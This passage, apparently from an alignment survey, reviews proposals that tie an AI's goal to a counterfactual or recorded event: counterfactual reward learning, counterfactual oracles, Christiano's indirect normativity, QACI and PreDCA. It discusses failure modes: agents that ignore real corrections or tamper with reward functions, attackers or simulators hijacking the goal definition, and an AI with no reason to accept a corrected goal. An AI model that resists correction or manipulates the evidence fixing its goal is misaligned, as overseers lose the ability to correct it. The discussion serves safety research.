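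The experimenters score both agents by the goal that only the counterfactual agent is maximising, so the comparison favours that agent. If they had chosen the father as the default, his answer would have counted as correct. The experiment shows that an agent may avoid questions or ask pointless ones when its actions affect its goal, but not how to choose a default policy whose answer deserves to be the goal. The experimenters also built in the agents' rules for updating beliefs, so Q-learning only had to find a route. Working out what someone would have said is much harder outside a gridworld.

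### Predicting the correction a user would have made

The same idea works for a reward function that users update. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that predicts the reward function its users would have installed if it had followed a fixed "safe" policy, and then maximises that *counterfactual reward function*. In their gridworld with rocks and diamonds, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes updates, it can predict that the user would have told it to gather diamonds, and start gathering them immediately, even though its current reward function rewards rocks.

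Such an agent has little reason to tamper with its real reward function. Its only possible reason is to make that function more informative about the counterfactual one, under the same assumptions that keep an agent planning with its current reward function from tampering.

Unlike a direct learner, this agent doesn't need its designers to supply a rule connecting the user's wants to the data. An update to a reward function is an observable event, so the agent can learn what causes it. Everitt and colleagues require those causes to be stable, so that they work the same way in the real world and the imagined one. They also warn that the calculations can take a lot of computing power. The agent still learns only what the user would have installed, which may contain the user's mistakes.

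The main drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction. Suppose the agent breaks a vase on its way to a diamond, and the user then adds a penalty for broken vases. If the agent had spent the day standing beside the user, the vase would have survived and the user might never have thought of the penalty. The agent therefore leaves the penalty out of its goal and may break the next vase too.

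Users probably make many corrections in response to an agent's actions, so this could happen often. A more adventurous safe policy would prompt more of the corrections users need to make, but would also influence the users more. Everitt and colleagues' remedy, as for a direct learner, is an agent that lets users replace its learning process with one that follows their actual updates.

### What would have happened if the machine had stayed off

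The condition "if nobody had switched the agent on" leaves much unspecified. In the usual method for evaluating such a condition, the agent infers the background facts from what it has observed, supposes that the switch was off, and predicts what would have followed. For example, it might learn that the user had a recipe for apricot tart open that morning and predict that, with the switch off, the user would have written "apricot".

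But the user would also have noticed that the machine wasn't working, and might have spent the hour looking for a fuse and left the envelope empty. The condition can also be read to include whatever would have led the designers to leave the machine off. Perhaps they would have found a fault in it, and the note would have included something about that. The designers have to specify which change they mean and what the people in the imagined world believe about the machine.

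One comment on *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow* says that most of the difficulty is in getting a program to find the common-sense model of the world that a counterfactual assumes. Another says that people construct counterfactuals for a purpose, so the purpose should determine which one to use. In the envelope example, the purpose is to learn what an uninfluenced user wants, which suggests imagining a user who doesn't know the machine is off.

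Designers can make such a counterfactual happen some of the time. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, which Armstrong and colleagues consider a version of their method. A random device sometimes erases the oracle's answer before anyone reads it. The oracle gets a score only when this happens, based on how well the erased answer predicted what happened next. Since nobody reads the scored answers, they can't influence the events that determine the score.

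In the same way, designers could leave the envelope agent off on randomly chosen days and let it learn from the notes the user writes on those days. This works less well if the agent's earlier actions have lasting effects. If the agent spends Monday persuading the user that peaches are best, it may influence Tuesday's note even if it is off on Tuesday.

### A person's verdict as a mathematical result

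A note in an envelope might be enough for one task, but some proposals try to fix a whole system of values. In the general form given by Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the utility of a possible world is how good the designer would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. The agent also needs a definition of what would happen if it took a given action, and the entry argues that people can leave that question to the AI as well.

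Christiano tried to make the idealised reflection precise in his 2012 formalisation of indirect normativity. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) outlines how it works:

1. The designers define a mathematical model of one person's brain.
2. They specify a simulated environment in which the model can spend centuries thinking about what is good.
3. The AI's utility function $U$ is whatever utility function the model finally chooses.

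The model's choice is as definite as the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which nobody could find by counting. Without running the simulation, the AI can reason about the likely result and act on its best estimate, much as a mathematician can estimate the number of primes. Flattering or threatening living people wouldn't change the model's choice.

Christiano's approach fixes the goal using data about a particular person and the rules of the simulated environment. The designers record the data and define the model of the person as, roughly, the simplest one that accounts for it, so they don't need a finished brain emulation. The definition therefore has to locate in the physical world the brain that produced the recording. If a simpler program could produce the same recording in some other way, the definition would pick out that program instead.

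*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the formal definition conceals ethical choices. For example, the model could leave out hunger, because hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, or include it, because experiencing hunger helps people sympathise with those who suffer. Someone also has to choose which person to simulate and for how long. If these choices lead to a function $U'$ that is only close to $U$, an AI that maximises $U'$ may act very differently from one that maximises $U$.

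A simulated person might also come under pressure from imagined agents. *An argument against indirect normativity* combines Christiano's idea with the "basilisk", a future AI that blackmails people who think about it. A person with centuries to think and a powerful computer could presumably imagine many such threats and might give in to one. One participant in the discussion accepts this as a weakness of the approach. A similar danger arises if the simulated person tries to predict the real AI, because the AI's behaviour could then affect the prediction and therefore the goal. The person could avoid this by not considering what the AI will do.

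Christiano claims that, as far as he knows, the formalisation was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. But he doesn't think it adequately solves the problem of controlling AI.

### A question inserted into a file

Tamsin Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI) uses a file on a computer as its fixed point. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, describe a calculation that would give every action available to an AI a score. In outline, it goes as follows:

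1. The designers store a file $q$ on a computer. They also record a large body of data before creating the file and another one afterwards, but before launching the AI, to identify where and when all this happens.
2. The AI considers every possible universe that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones, and looks for the file and the two bodies of data in each.
3. It imagines that the file had contained something else of the same length, such as a request for a good way to score actions.
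4. It predicts what would have happened next and looks for a file containing the answer.
5. It treats the answer as a piece of mathematics, which it evaluates to obtain a score for each action.
6. It combines the scores from the different universes and chooses an action that does well.

The answer file might come from someone who reads the question and has a limited time to reply. Their reply can be a program that asks further questions, because the program receives everything it needs to replace the original question with another. A person who runs out of time on a hard problem could therefore write down their progress and pass it to an imagined copy of themselves, who would have the full time limit again.

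The calculation uses pairs of programs to find a file in a complete description of the universe. The first program splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, for example by extracting a certain range of a laptop's memory. The second puts the two parts back together and can swap in a different file. The calculation gives less weight to programs that are long or slow, and more weight to altered worlds whose past closely resembles the real one.

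Leake and Persson believe they have filled in most of the critical details, but they leave some open, including the exact hash function and the best way to combine scores. They also assume an AI that can make good guesses about the result, although no computer could check every possible universe.

### Looking for the agents that came first

Vanessa Kosoy's *PreDCA* (2022), short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", ties the AI's goal to the AI's own origins. The AI searches its model of the universe for precursors, which are agents whose choices determined whether the AI would run. A programmer is a precursor if the AI would not be running had she chosen differently. The manager who approved the project may also be one. The AI then classifies the precursors to pick out the intended user, works out what that user wants, and helps bring it about.

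In Kosoy's method for inferring the user's goal, a possible goal gains support if the user serves it much better than a random policy would. Suppose only one random policy in 1,000 is as good as the user's at obtaining apricots, while one in ten is as good at obtaining peaches. If the two goals are equally simple, the apricot goal is 100 times as probable. The goal "anything at all is fine" gains no support, because every policy serves it equally well.

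This requires the AI to locate agents in physics by finding out which programs the universe is running and which of them count as agents. Kosoy relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory she has been developing, to answer these questions precisely. PreDCA is a theoretical outline rather than a runnable algorithm. Kosoy later renamed it *physicalist superimitation*.

### When the description fits something else

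Each of these definitions could pick out an event that the designers didn't intend. Someone else, such as a later civilisation or a rival AI, could copy the QACI file and give it a different answer. They could also simulate the person in Christiano's proposal, or a world in which they are PreDCA's precursors.

Leake and Persson include two safeguards. To guard against attackers planting their own copies of the file, the calculation favors the matching states that are closest in time to the recorded data. If the real file appeared two hours after the first recording and a copy appeared a century later, it selects the real one. The answer must also begin with a signature, a long number computed from the answer and the question together. A random stretch of memory is therefore very unlikely to count as an answer, and an answer to one question can't serve as the answer to another.

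But anyone who knows the question and the method can compute the signature, so it doesn't prove who wrote the answer. The timing rule also doesn't exclude a simulation that reproduces the whole sequence of events at the right intervals. The result then depends on how much weight the simulation receives. One simplicity formula that Leake and Persson suggest divides a program's weight by four for each extra bit of length. If the attacker's version of events took ten fewer bits to describe than the real one, it would receive about a million times as much weight. They worry about hijacked simulations and consider a different kind of scoring function, but they aren't sure it would help.

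PreDCA's classification step has the same problem. If the AI takes seriously the possibility that it is running in a simulation, the simulators are precursors too. The AI must distinguish them from the intended user, for instance by excluding agents far more intelligent than a human.

Evidence about the event that fixes the goal can also be tampered with afterwards. QACI limits this risk by having the AI choose a single action based on a fixed set of observations. The AI can't forge the recordings before it uses them, because it hasn't acted yet. However, that action could be to launch another program that keeps acting for years. If the new program has to work out the goal again from files on the internet, anyone who can alter those files, including the program itself, may be able to mislead it.

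### A goal that nobody can update

An agent that follows a note the user wrote an hour ago has no reason to listen if the user changes their mind, for example after writing "apricot" and then learning that a guest is allergic to apricots. The user could have written "apricot, unless I tell you otherwise", but then the agent's goal would depend partly on what the user says later, and the agent might have a reason to influence what the user says.

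Christiano's proposal and QACI let people change their minds during the imagined reflection. Christiano's simulated person can reconsider for centuries, and the people who answer QACI's questions can pass a problem through many intervals. Any of these people could also decide that the AI should consult living people before doing anything drastic. Reflection helps with mistakes that careful thought would reveal, but it helps less if a person would have changed their mind only because of something that happened after the recording, such as the birth of a child.

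Errors in the definition itself are harder to correct. Suppose that centuries alone in a simulated room would drive the person mad, and the designers realise this a week after launch. The AI's goal is still whatever the person in that room would choose. The AI has no reason to accept a better room unless the person thought to ask for one before going mad.
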